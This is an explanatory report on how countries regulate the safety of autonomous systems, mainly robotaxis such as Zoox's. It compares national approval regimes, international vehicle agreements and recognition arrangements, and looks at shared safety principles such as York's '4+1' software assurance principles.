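# Harmonising Safety Regulation of AI and Autonomous Systems Across Countries Through Shared Principles

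## Why autonomous systems face different safety rules in different countries

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the world without a human directing each step. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include ships, drones, inspection robots and medical devices. Companies develop these machines for many markets at once, but safety law remains mostly national. Each country, or bloc of countries, has its own regime of laws, standards and authorities for controlling the safety of a kind of product. Governments have tried for decades to narrow the gaps through harmonisation, which means making their requirements the same or closer to each other. A newer proposal would leave the rules different, identify the safety principles underlying them, and let evidence and lessons gained under one regime count under another.

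Cars are the easiest place to see what that proposal is up against.

### One robotaxi in four markets

Amazon's subsidiary Zoox builds a robotaxi with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. It already carries passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Suppose Zoox also offered the same vehicle in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China.

In the United States, no authority approves a car's safety before it goes on sale. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards and labels it to say so, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests and investigates afterwards. NHTSA (2020) restated that the test procedures in those standards bind only its own compliance testing, so a maker does not have to build a car that can be tested that way. Self-certification still has limits when the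 standards assume a human driver. NHTSA investigated Zoox over its certification, and Just Auto reported that the agency closed the case in 2025 with a first exemption and required Zoox to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met every applicable standard.

NHTSA (2026) then granted Zoox a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on rear visibility, windscreen wipers and brakes, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It did so on the ground that full compliance would keep off the market a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox still needs state and local approval before it can charge for rides (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

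NHTSA could assess whether Zoox's vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, but how well it drives in traffic was largely outside the review. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency acknowledged in its ruling that no federal performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the human driver, and that it cannot use an exemption to demand a higher level of safety. Tesla expects to certify its two-seat Cybercab itself and sell it without an exemption.

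The European Union instead requires type approval, which is an authority's permission for a product design before anyone may sell it. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) explains that Regulation 2018/858 covers all new vehicles and their parts, and that the authority granting an approval must keep checking that cars leaving the factory match the approved type. According to the law firm CMS, the EU brought driverless cars into this framework through its General Safety Regulation, without writing a separate law for them. Detailed rules for fully automated vehicles followed in 2022, at first only for small production runs. These rules add the driving software to the examination, so Zoox would have to provide evidence about how its vehicles drive before its first sale.

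In Britain the vehicle would probably not get past the first step, vehicle approval. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the guidance for companies that want to run cars without a safety driver, warns that designs with no driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to be approvable yet, because nobody has adapted the approval rules to them. A more conventional driverless car could proceed, but it would also need a special order exempting it from rules it cannot obey (such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended), a listing as self-driving, and a permit if it carries passengers. To get the order, the applicant must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In London the local transport authority must also consent to the passenger permit.

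Britain's permit rules were due to take effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. London's first robotaxi service bypassed them. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars, which the British start-up Wayve runs with Uber, hold private hire licences, so the law requires a human on board. The full British regime should arrive in the second half of 2027.

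China also approves cars before sale, but it uses its own mandatory national standards and is not part of the UN agreement under which many type-approval countries accept one another's certificates. In November 2023, four ministries started a pilot approval programme for highly automated cars. Permission depends on the operator and the location as well as the car's design, because the manufacturer applies jointly with the company that will operate the cars, and they may drive only in designated areas of a participating city.

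### What a rule demands and when anyone checks it

The Zoox case combines differences in when vehicles are checked and in what the rule requires. Under type approval, the check comes before the sale, while under self-certification it comes after.

Safety rules can be prescriptive, mandating or forbidding a specific thing, or goal-based, stating the safety result and leaving the means to the developer. Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, takes examples of each from a British government paper: "do not exceed 70mph" is prescriptive and "drive prudently" is goal-based. The American rule on mirrors is prescriptive, and it serves no useful purpose for a car with no one to look in them. Britain's ten draft safety principles, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), are goal-based. One is that self-driving vehicles should predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively,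 and it doesn't mention sensors.

Regulators can use either prescriptive or general rules, whether they check vehicles before or after sale. A type-approval authority, which checks vehicles before sale, can apply a prescriptive rule such as a maximum braking distance. Applying general rules after sale is harder in the United States, because the statute governing vehicle standards requires them to be objective, so a test must give the same result whoever runs it. A rule such as "drive prudently" would not qualify. NHTSA has announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first driving standards that could meet this requirement.

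Goal-based rules need a vocabulary for arguing that a developer has met the goal, and a real fault helps explain that vocabulary. According to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, Zoox recently recalled its software because of how its cars drove in heavy smoke.

- A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Here, a car drives into smoke too thick for its sensors.
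- Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The same smoke hazard is a small risk for a few cars in a wet city and a larger one for a big fleet in a region with wildfires.
- The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which the system should work safely. A developer might write "city streets, up to 45 mph, no heavy smoke", and then has to show that the car can tell when it is about to leave those limits.
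- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. One branch of it might claim that the car always stops in a safe place before visibility drops too far, with simulations and track tests underneath.
- A safety management system is the organisation's own set of processes for finding, controlling and monitoring risks over the product's life. It decides whether a report of one car in smoke reaches an engineer, and whether the correction reaches every other car.

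The British pilot scheme requires all of this in writing. It also requires in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting safety data once the system is in use. The company must send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a reportable event and a fuller report within 30 days.

A US proposal in the Federal Register distinguishes automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task without needing an attentive human, from driver assistance, which needs a human to supervise continuously. Two products can steer through the same junction in the same way but fall under different laws because a person is still responsible for supervising one of them.

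### Why learned behaviour strains the older rules

Prescriptive testing worked well for parts whose failures engineers could list. Smith gives the example of aircraft propellers, for which regulators have a short, defined list of hazardous effects and the designer shows that no component failure leads to any of them. He notes that no such list exists for a system that keeps a car in its lane by itself. A pass-or-fail test for every relevant aspect of that system's behaviour is arguably infeasible, so tests become one kind of evidence among several in a safety case.

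Safety rules differ between countries partly because nobody writes down how an autonomous car should behave, so an inspector has no document to compare it against. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that engineers train a model on data, so the assumptions about how the world works are in the training data and the model's architecture, and the assumptions about where the system may be used are in the test data.

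A system's behaviour also changes after inspection. Ullrich and colleagues argue that developers cannot validate a general model first and then adapt it, because further training alters the weights (the numbers inside the model that determine what it does) and makes the earlier validation obsolete. The same reasoning applies to an update sent to cars already on the road. This argument is perhaps too strong, because test results may lapse with each new version, but the scenarios, test methods and list of known hazards carry over, and those are a good part of what one regulator could hope to learn from another.

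Both systems of control have difficulty with vehicles that keep changing. Under type approval, an authority checks that each car produced matches the approved one, a comparison that makes less sense once the approved car has itself changed. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a single fixed set of conditions for a driverless vehicle's lifetime often proved impractical, because a small, low-speed service can develop entirely different capabilities. The agency now attaches "operational authorizations" to exemptions, including Zoox's, and rewrites them as the technology matures.

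Differences in environment are another reason. A braking test gives much the same result in Ohio and Bavaria, but a record of safe driving in one place may not predict safe driving in the other, because a learned system can behave differently when the data it meets stop resembling the data it learned from. Ullrich and colleagues found it still unclear how such shifts affect safety. London is a fair example of a shift. *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a medieval layout full of buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians. The environment also matters for systems other than cars. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where participants discussed railway inspection robots that have to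 cope with trespassers, something human-operated systems often handle better.

### The costs of divergence, and the reasons for it

The usual complaint about different rules is that they raise costs. The Department for Transport says international harmonisation makes it cheaper to enter a market, helps deployments cross borders and spreads safety technology faster. Ullrich and colleagues say AI rules vary widely around the world, which creates an extra hurdle for products meant for several markets. NHTSA makes a similar complaint about the patchwork of rules inside the United States. None of the three estimates the cost, and two are government bodies explaining a policy they already favour.

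A less familiar drawback is that regulators have less evidence to learn from. The Department for Transport considered a numerical safety target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out of the draft principles. For some years, British deployments will be too small to show with statistical confidence whether the cars had met such a target. If a country in that position also ignored foreign evidence, it would be making decisions with too little information and would have to discover the smoke problem for itself.

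Some divergence has good reasons, because roads and the people who use them differ between countries. Under Britain's tenth draft principle, vehicles should take account of local conditions where they operate, and any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable places. The department cites research by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, but notes that the finding concerns one company outside the UK. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is more sceptical and remains unconvinced that safety claims based on studies in US cities will apply to London's complex road network. The two British public bodies gave American evidence different weight, although both work under the same national law.

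Legal tradition is a weak justification for different safety rules because it is partly a choice. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars for safety, but Deka and Sarkar point out that it forbids the sale of a new car without a government emissions certificate. Tradition still binds officials, since NHTSA cannot apply a standard that its statute would not let it enforce, even if British regulators consider that standard sensible.

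Countries also differ in how much risk they tolerate, and a foreign regulator has no standing to call another country's choice mistaken. When the Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform in Britain, asked how safe driverless cars should be, respondents agreed that they should be safer than human drivers in general but were divided beyond that. In a later consultation, 56% backed the "competent and careful" driver as the standard and 39% opposed it, several of them because they wanted a stricter one. The government has kept that standard in its draft, partly because a stricter one would impose requirements on developers beyond the international rules. Harmonisation can therefore affect how much safety a country requires, as well as the paperwork.

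One can roughly judge whether a difference between two countries' rules is justified by asking if it would remain once both regulators knew all the same facts. With the same facts, regulators would not require mirrors in a car without a driver, but those in London might still doubt evidence from American streets.

### The argument for trusting another country's process

Advocates of working through shared principles seldom set out their reasoning in full. It can be reconstructed as four premises, the last of which should follow from the other three.

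1. Different regimes share the same safety aims.
2. Regulators can state those aims as principles definite enough to decide cases.
3. Evidence and lessons from one regime bear on decisions in another.
4. So one regulator can rely on another's safety process.

The first premise requires regimes to agree on hazard and risk, that is, to count the same things as harm and accept roughly similar amounts of it. The wording of the law gives the premise some support. Britain requires vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, and the American exemption requires them to be as safe overall as a compliant car. But the American test compares two vehicles and leaves out the driver, so the standards may be less alike than they sound.

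A shared principle is a general safety requirement that several regimes accept and that each implements through its own detailed rules. The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving are an attempt at something similar for cars, and a University of Warwick programme is looking for principles that hold across road, sea and air. Such principles can be hard to apply, because two honest inspectors could watch the same drive and disagree about whether the car responded "proactively". For one type of system, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more precise rule that defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. That definition would let inspectors decide such cases, but it is no longer clear that Britain or Japan shares the principle.

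Premise three relies on the ODD, the safety case and transferable safety learning, which covers methods, hazard knowledge, incident lessons and test evidence that remain valid in another setting. The London committee's doubts about this premise apply most to crash rates, which depend on both the car's ability and the streets it drove on, and much less to the lesson that heavy smoke makes a certain kind of software fail.

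The fourth premise depends on reliance, which means using another regulator's assessment as evidence while still making one's own decision. It also depends on safety management systems and in-service monitoring, since these are most of what the other regulator has assessed. It involves a granting authority, which issues an approval, and a receiving authority, which is asked to accept it. This premise could be false even if the first three are true, because the organisations that apply good principles and assess relevant evidence make mistakes.

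Deka and Sarkar collected thirteen cases, made public between 2012 and 2024, in which carmakers' or suppliers' compliance documents turned out to be false or irregular. The cases include irregularities in Japanese approval applications that Toyota, Mazda, Yamaha, Honda and Suzuki all acknowledged on the same day in June 2024. Routine verification uncovered none of the thirteen, so a certificate from a respected authority can rest on bad tests for years. The sample is biased because falsifications that inspectors catch early rarely become public scandals, and it therefore can't be used to estimate how often the checks work. An authority asked to accept another country's certificate would still want some reason to believe that the granting authority notices when a maker's evidence is wrong and passes the news on.

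## Ways to bridge national rules: identical rules, mutual recognition, equivalence and reliance

The legal arrangement between two countries determines whether an authority in one can act on its doubts about a certificate from the other. There are four main arrangements, and politicians often use the name of one while describing another. The arrangements differ in whether the countries' rules must be the same, who decides that a product can go on sale, and whether the receiving country can refuse it.

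Identical rules are the fullest form of harmonisation. Two countries write the same requirement into their laws, but each still checks products itself. Mutual recognition is an agreement that an approval from one jurisdiction is valid in the others. Equivalence is a finding that another jurisdiction's different rules achieve the same level of safety. Reliance, by contrast, leaves each decision with the receiving authority. A crosswalk is a table that maps one framework's requirements onto another's and has no legal effect.

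| Form | Must the rules be the same? | Who decides? | Can the receiving country refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules alone | Yes | Each country, for its own market | Yes, if its own check finds a fault |
| Mutual recognition | Usually | The granting authority | Only on the grounds in the agreement |
| Equivalence | No | The receiving authority, once, about the rules | Freely before the finding; afterwards only for non-compliance, or by withdrawing the finding |
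| Reliance | No | The receiving authority, about each product | Yes |
| Crosswalk | No | Nobody | Yes, as before |

### The 1958 agreement: one approval for many markets

The UN's 1958 vehicle agreement combines identical rules with mutual recognition. The United Nations (2016) published the current version, which took effect on 14 September 2017 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement*. It works like this:

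1. A committee of all the members votes on a draft UN Regulation, which is a technical rule for one subject, such as headlamps. The draft needs four-fifths of the votes cast.
2. The UN Secretary-General notifies every member, and the draft becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The draft on automated driving is at this stage, since the United Nations (2026) sent out the notice on 30 July.
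3. The regulation takes effect for every member that has neither objected nor opted out. A country can belong to the agreement and apply only some of the regulations, or none.
4. A maker takes its product to the authority of any country that applies the regulation. That authority, or a laboratory it designates, tests the product. The authority also checks that the factory can keep producing the same thing.
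5. Every other country applying the regulation must then accept the approval. It may not ask for more tests, paperwork or markings.

A country can refuse approved products only on narrow grounds. If Japan finds that headlamps with a German approval don't match the approved design or don't meet the regulation, it tells the German authority, which has to get the fault corrected. If the fault concerns the technical requirements, Japan may ban sales in the meantime, and Germany must withdraw the approval if the fault isn't corrected within three months, or six if no other country objects to an extension.

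Japan can't refuse the headlamps on the grounds that it now thinks the regulation is too weak. *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide from OICA, the international carmakers' association, explains that a country applying a regulation may also admit products built to other standards, or require nothing at all, but can't require anything different from the UN text. A country that wants stricter rules has to persuade the others to amend the regulation, or give a year's notice and stop applying it.

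New technology has a separate procedure. If a product breaks an existing requirement because nobody foresaw its technology, an authority can approve it only if four-fifths of the countries voting authorise the approval.

### The 1998 agreement: a common text and no recognition

The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) operates alongside the older treaty and provides only the shared text. A member proposes a global technical regulation, and a working party of experts compares it with existing rules or, on a new subject, studies its feasibility and cost-effectiveness. The members then vote by consensus, so one objection stops a proposal, although an objector that gives no written explanation within 60 days counts as having voted yes.

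Each member that voted in favour must put the text through its own process for making such rules. It can decline to adopt the text, giving its reasons in writing, but until it decides, it must report on progress every year. It can also set stricter rules of its own, or admit products that meet the global text without making that text law. No member has to accept another's approvals, so a carmaker with a Japanese approval would still have to certify the same car itself in the United States.

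Pedestrian protection shows how loosely this procedure binds members. They established a global regulation on it in 2008. According to the European Transport Safety Council's table *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, in September 2024 NHTSA proposed bringing the regulation into American law, but the United States still has no such requirement. The same procedure governs the global text on automated driving. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA said members would be expected to start incorporating "parts or all" of that text.

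### Why the United States joined only one of them

The United States helped lead the negotiations for the 1998 agreement because the 1958 one did not suit it. NHTSA explained in a Federal Register policy statement (2000) that the 1958 forum had originally been mostly European, and that the agency's enforcement procedures had ruled out an obligation to recognise other countries' approvals. Members amended the 1958 agreement in 1995 to make joining easier, but the United States wanted further changes and eventually preferred a parallel treaty, which it was the first to sign. Joining the 1998 agreement gave it a vote on global rules and ensured that the drafters would consider American standards.

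The 1958 agreement lists self-certification as an alternative way of applying a regulation. This contradicts the claim by VDA, the German carmakers' association, that self-certification fundamentally bars the United States from the agreement. OICA calls membership "perfectly possible" for a self-certifying country, where the maker would certify its own car and could produce a UN approval as additional proof.

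NHTSA named what seems to be the real obstacle. If the United States joined and applied a UN Regulation, it would have to treat a part with a foreign approval as complying with American law, whereas NHTSA now enforces that law through its own tests of vehicles already on sale. The United States could presumably join legally without applying any regulations, but that would achieve little.

### Accepting rules that differ

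Both vehicle agreements start from a common text, but mutual recognition inside the European Union can also work without one. This follows from a 1979 European Court of Justice ruling on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with between 15% and 20% alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%. The court held that Germany could not keep out a drink lawfully made and sold in France unless the German rule served an overriding need, such as public health or fair dealing with consumers. It reasoned that a label with the alcohol content would inform buyers well enough.

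The principle covers goods for which the EU has no common rules, which excludes most of what matters in a car. It also fits the definition of mutual recognition only loosely, because the receiving country accepts a product that was lawfully sold elsewhere, even if nobody ever approved it. The receiving authority can still refuse a product, but it must justify the refusal. Under an EU regulation that has applied since 2020, the authority must give its reasons, and the seller can normally keep selling the product while the authority assesses it.

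Under equivalence, the receiving authority must be satisfied before anything enters. Japan's Cabinet Office describes a rule-by-rule version, in which the government accepted particular American standards, including one for sudden braking from 30 mph, after technical studies found them equivalent to Japan's own.

Aviation regulators apply the same idea to a whole system of certification. Under an agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since 2011, each side has examined how the other certifies aircraft and accepts that the results are comparable. When Airbus wants to sell a new aircraft type in America, the European agency EASA certifies the design first. The American regulator, the FAA, then issues its own certificate, accepting most of EASA's findings and concentrating on novel features and differences between the two sets of standards. Many parts and minor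 changes get no second review. Either authority can still review a design more closely when it has reason to. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, EASA did its own review and let the type fly again in January 2021, about two months after the FAA.

Japan's latest arrangement for American cars began as a trade concession. Since 16 February, Japan has treated cars certified under US procedures as complying with its own rules once the transport minister certifies them, according to MLex's *Japan creates fast-track approval for US-made cars under tariff pact* (2026). Vimal (2026), in *Japan to streamline safety approval for US-built vehicles*, reports that officials assess the American compliance documents instead of requiring new tests. Toyota put its American-built Tundra pickup and Highlander SUV on sale in Tokyo under the scheme on 2 April (Toyota, 2026). Japan was meanwhile tightening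 its domestic scheme. Deka and Sarkar note that the last stage took effect on 1 April and added sampling tests on production vehicles in response to the falsification cases of 2024.

The European Union and the United States announced something similar in August 2025, saying in a joint statement that they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars (quoted in ETSC's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads*, 2025). This would be closer to equivalence than to mutual recognition, because under American self-certification there are no approvals for Europe to recognise, only standards and makers' declarations. In May 2026, the European Commission (2026) still described the statement as the basis for further cooperation.

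### Keeping the decision at home

Reliance requires the least of the receiving authority. In the modest form of reliance, the authority accepts another body's test results. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Road Vehicles Law* explains that Japan accepts test data on imported vehicles from foreign institutes that its transport ministry has designated, but the minister still decides whether the vehicle type meets Japanese requirements.

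Medical devices have a larger version, the Medical Device Single Audit Program. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share a single audit of a manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its internal processes for designing and making devices. An auditing company vetted by the regulators checks the manufacturer against an international standard, ISO 13485, and the requirements of each country where it sells. All five regulators can use the report. The American regulator, the FDA, accepts it in place of a routine inspection but can still inspect when it suspects a problem, while Canada has required the audit for most devices since 2019. Each country still decides for itself whether to approve a device, so one could license a product that another rejects.

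Here a private company does the assessment under the regulators' joint supervision, so they rely on a common auditor more than on one another. Regulators may accept this more easily than a rival authority's judgement, but they have to agree on how to choose and supervise the auditors.

The proposal to work through shared principles fits reliance best because it leaves national rules and national decisions in place. Equivalence would also require two regulators that apply the same principle through different rules to agree that the results are equally safe.

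A crosswalk can help countries prepare for any of these approaches. Each row lists a requirement from one framework beside its counterpart in the other, or marks a gap if there is none. The UN group drafting rules for automated driving used something similar. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rule-making, lists several side-by-side versions of the draft texts for the 1958 and 1998 Agreements among the project's 278 documents for 2025.

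A matching row in a comparison table can mislead because the rules it pairs may differ in timing and content. ETSC's table pairs the European and American rules on automatic emergency braking. The European rule has applied to all new cars since July 2024, initially only for braking behind other vehicles. The American rule is more stringent and is due in September 2029, subject to a court case. Knowing only that both rules exist would be of little use to someone designing a brake system.

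### One delivery van under each arrangement

The maker of a driverless delivery van approved in country A might want to sell it in country B. Country A requires the van to stop for a dummy pedestrian on a test track in daylight. Country B requires this test both in daylight and at night, and the van has never attempted it at night.

- **Identical rules alone.** A and B agree on one text that includes the night test. The van must now pass at night for both markets, and B still carries out its own check.
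- **Mutual recognition of a common text.** A runs both tests once and B must admit the van. Had the two countries settled on the daylight test alone, B would have to admit a van that nobody had tested in the dark.
- **Mutual recognition on the Cassis model.** The van enters B with only its daylight test, unless B can show that the danger at night justifies keeping it out.
- **Equivalence.** B compares the two sets of rules and finds A's as good as its own on everything except pedestrians. The van needs a night test and nothing more. If trade negotiators had declared all of A's rules equivalent in one go, it would need no test.
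- **Reliance.** B's officials read A's report, accept the daylight result and ask for a night test, or perhaps for records of how the van behaves after dark on A's streets. They can still refuse it.
- **Crosswalk.** The maker finds out from a table that the night test is the only gap. B's procedure stays as it was.

The van is equally safe under all of these arrangements unless someone requires it to take the night test. Mutual recognition of a common text and reliance both spare the maker a second daylight test, but B gives up far more control under mutual recognition.

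Figures for the savings are hard to find. OICA says mutual recognition reduces the time and cost of design, manufacture and approval, but doesn't say by how much. Experts interviewed for Noble's *Here’s what reciprocal recognition of U.S., EU vehicle regulations could mean* expected an EU–US deal to cut carmakers' expenses, but that was a forecast. The clearest evidence is of specific checks that have been removed. Jiji Press' *Japan Simplifies Import Procedures for U.S.-Made Vehicles* reports that Japan dropped extra exhaust and noise tests for cars that already meet American standards. Similarly, a device maker selling in all five countries of the audit programme can replace several audits with one. Neither example shows how much money or time a company saves, or whether faults that the old checks would have caught are now missed.

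### What world trade rules favour

Trade law gives governments a reason to prefer some of these forms. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to keep product rules from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade. A member that regulates a product must base its rule on a relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's purpose. If the rule follows the standard and has a legitimate aim such as safety, the law presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle, and a challenger has to prove otherwise.

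The duty on equivalence is much weaker. Members must give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's different rules, provided they are satisfied that those rules fulfil the objectives of their own rules, but they can still refuse. The agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition of test results and certificates, but doesn't require them to reach a deal.

American consumer groups worried about the preference for international standards. In comments that NHTSA summarised in the Federal Register, Public Citizen feared that another country could successfully challenge a stricter American vehicle standard at the WTO, even if the standard was amply supported by evidence under American law. The group also asked whether a UN vehicle rule would count as an international standard if only the United States and some European countries had helped write it. The WTO agreement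 recognises each country's right to protect life and health, so a stricter rule isn't unlawful in itself. But a country that departs from an international standard may have to justify its rule both at home and to other countries.

### Lowering strong rules and freezing weak ones

Safety groups object that bridging national rules can weaken safety standards in the country with stricter rules. ETSC's *EU Must Not Follow Japan’s Lead on Vehicle Safety in Trade Talks* (2025) called Japan's concession a dangerous precedent. On the transatlantic deal, ETSC's spokesman told Euronews (2025) that Europe requires automatic emergency braking, pedestrian protection tests and lane-keeping systems, and America does not. ETSC's comparison lists 21 such systems and measures, including truck guards that stop a car from sliding underneath. In a letter published by ETSC (2025), cities and civil society groups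 warned that accepting American standards across the board would "open the floodgates" to large pickups, some of which already enter Europe through a loophole.

The comparison deliberately lists only what Europe requires and the United States does not. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for the US industry, replies that many carmakers find the American system harder to satisfy. It says they design vehicles to perform well above the minimum because NHTSA can pick a new vehicle at random and test it. That may well be true of requirements that Europe and the United States share, but where the United States has no rule, such as a pedestrian test, carmakers have no American minimum to exceed.

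Under the 1958 agreement, the greater danger is that rules stagnate. A country applying a regulation cannot demand more than the text requires, and improving the text takes a four-fifths majority, up from two-thirds before the latest revision. A little over a fifth of the votes can therefore block a stricter rule for everybody. However, countries are generally obliged to accept only approvals granted under the latest version of a regulation, so once an amendment passes, they can turn away products built to the old one. The treaty also calls for performance requirements wherever appropriate, which should become outdated more slowly than prescribed designs.

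The 1998 agreement was meant to deal with both dangers. One of its stated purposes is to ensure that actions under it don't reduce safety in any member's territory, and members keep the right to set stricter rules. A global regulation can also contain several levels of stringency, so a poorer country can start at a lower level without weakening the rules for others. Because of this freedom, manufacturers can't count on one design being enough everywhere, and a single objection can block a global regulation.

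The consumer groups who commented to NHTSA also worried that harmonising would take up the agency's time. They asked it not to harmonise just for tidiness, or when the same staff could be writing a significantly better standard. They also asked it to vote only for global rules at least as protective as American ones. NHTSA replied that safety was its foremost goal and promised to concentrate on raising American standards to the best foreign practice. It argued that working with other countries would provide more protection for the same public money. But it made these promises in a non-binding policy statement, and Public Citizen had warned that a new administration could easily ignore or revoke such a statement.

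## What a shared safety principle is, and which ones have been proposed

Equivalence and reliance both leave two countries with different rules, so officials need something to judge those rules against. A shared principle, which each country carries out in its own way, is meant to serve this purpose. But a principle that every country can agree to may not commit any of them to anything.

### Principles, rules, standards and values

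A value is something people hold to be good, such as safety or fairness. It gives them a reason to act but doesn't specify what to do. A rule specifies exactly what to do once certain facts hold, such as driving no faster than 70 mph where that is the limit. Principles lie in between. Like rules, they guide reasoning about what people ought to do, and Perry's *Two Models of Legal Principles* suggests that they are easiest to understand by comparison with rules. In the best-known comparison, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a rule either applies to a case or doesn't, while a principle has weight and can be outweighed by another principle. "Keep clear of other road users" is a principle in this sense, since a driverless car that gave it absolute priority would never join a motorway.

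The word "standard" is ambiguous. Lawyers use it for open-ended requirements such as reasonable care, which are close to principles, while engineers use it for detailed, published technical documents such as ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in cars.

In *Rules and Principles: A Theory of Legal Certainty* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that rules are more predictable than principles only for simple, stable activities in which nobody has much money at stake. For complex and changing activities with large economic interests, he thought principles gave more certainty, because regulators keep adding rules to cover new cases, the rules start to conflict, and well-advised companies find gaps between them. Part of his evidence came from nursing homes, where Australian inspectors, who had 31 broad outcomes to check, agreed with one another more often than American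 inspectors, who had hundreds of specific rules. No American inspector could keep all the rules in mind, so each enforced a different selection.

Driverless cars closely fit Braithwaite's description of a complex, changing and lucrative activity. But the Australian inspectors also discussed their judgements, and he thought this did much to make the principles certain. Inspectors in two countries would need some substitute for those discussions.

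Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, noticed a similar dependence in financial regulation. Her *Forms and paradoxes of principles-based regulation* (2008) explores seven paradoxes. One is that a principle worded in general terms can still have a precise meaning, provided the people who apply it already read it the same way. The one she stresses most is that regulating by principles can build trust between regulators and firms, but works badly until they have some.

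People can also share a principle without sharing their reasons for it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement in a 1995 article of that name. Judges who disagree about whether law should serve welfare or rights often agree on who should win a case. Similarly, a British official might say a robotaxi must not enter thick smoke because a careful and competent driver wouldn't, and an American official might say it must not because entering makes the vehicle less safe than a compliant car. They can reject the same software without settling which reason is better.

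Sunstein contrasted this with agreement on an abstraction among people who disagree about particular cases, which is how drafters often get constitutions adopted. The difference matters to safety regulators because one authority can use another's findings when the two agree about cases. Authorities that agree only on an abstraction will still have to resolve their disagreement when they assess a particular vehicle.

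### A test for content

A principle has content only if some realistic system or safety case would fail it. "Autonomous systems should be safe" has almost no content, because every developer will claim to comply and no inspector could disprove this without a more specific standard. Britain's draft principle that vehicles should respond to hazards proactively has more. A car that began to slow only after a child had stepped off the kerb would presumably fail it, however inspectors judged closer cases.

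For a principle to be shared, the regimes must fail roughly the same systems under it, not just use the same words. A principle that every existing system fails doesn't help in choosing between them. A principle can also pass the test without being a good one, as a ban on blue cars would.

### The York "4+1" principles

Probably the best-developed candidates for shared safety principles come from *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly at the University of York. They argued that the same four principles underlie the software standards for aircraft, cars and industrial electronics, along with a further one that governs how the four are carried out (hence "4+1"). They consider the principles constant across industries and projects. A short companion paper, *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (2013), sets out what a safety case has to show for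 each principle, which makes it fairly easy to say what would fail to meet it.

Principle 1 requires developers to work out how software could contribute to each hazard of the whole system, and to write safety requirements that address those contributions. For example, infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, can have a fault called key bounce, in which the software reads one keystroke as several. A nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour may then start a flow of 100. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received over 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, about 1% of them reports of deaths, and it traced some of the problems to software. Developers fail principle 1 if their safety case includes only a promise that the software will be correct, and does not name the particular failures that could hurt someone.

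Principle 2 requires engineers to preserve the intent of a broad requirement when they turn it into detailed ones. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had sensibly required that the spoilers and reverse thrust, which slow the aircraft on the runway, could not operate in the air. The software therefore checked for contact with the ground. It allowed the spoilers to operate only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it allowed reverse thrust only if the weight condition was met. The aircraft touched down banked to the right, with its weight on one side, and the wheel on the wet runway slid without spinning fast enough. As specified, the software blocked both systems until their conditions were met. The aircraft hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.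 A safety case does not meet this principle if it traces each detailed requirement back to a broader one without arguing that meeting the detail achieves the purpose.

Principle 3 is that software must satisfy its safety requirements. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because software shut down the descent engines too early. Investigators found that engineers had not adequately tested how the software handled brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. A safety case is inadequate if its tests leave out the dangerous condition. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately don't prescribe particular tests, so two authorities could accept the principle and still disagree about whether a developer has done enough.

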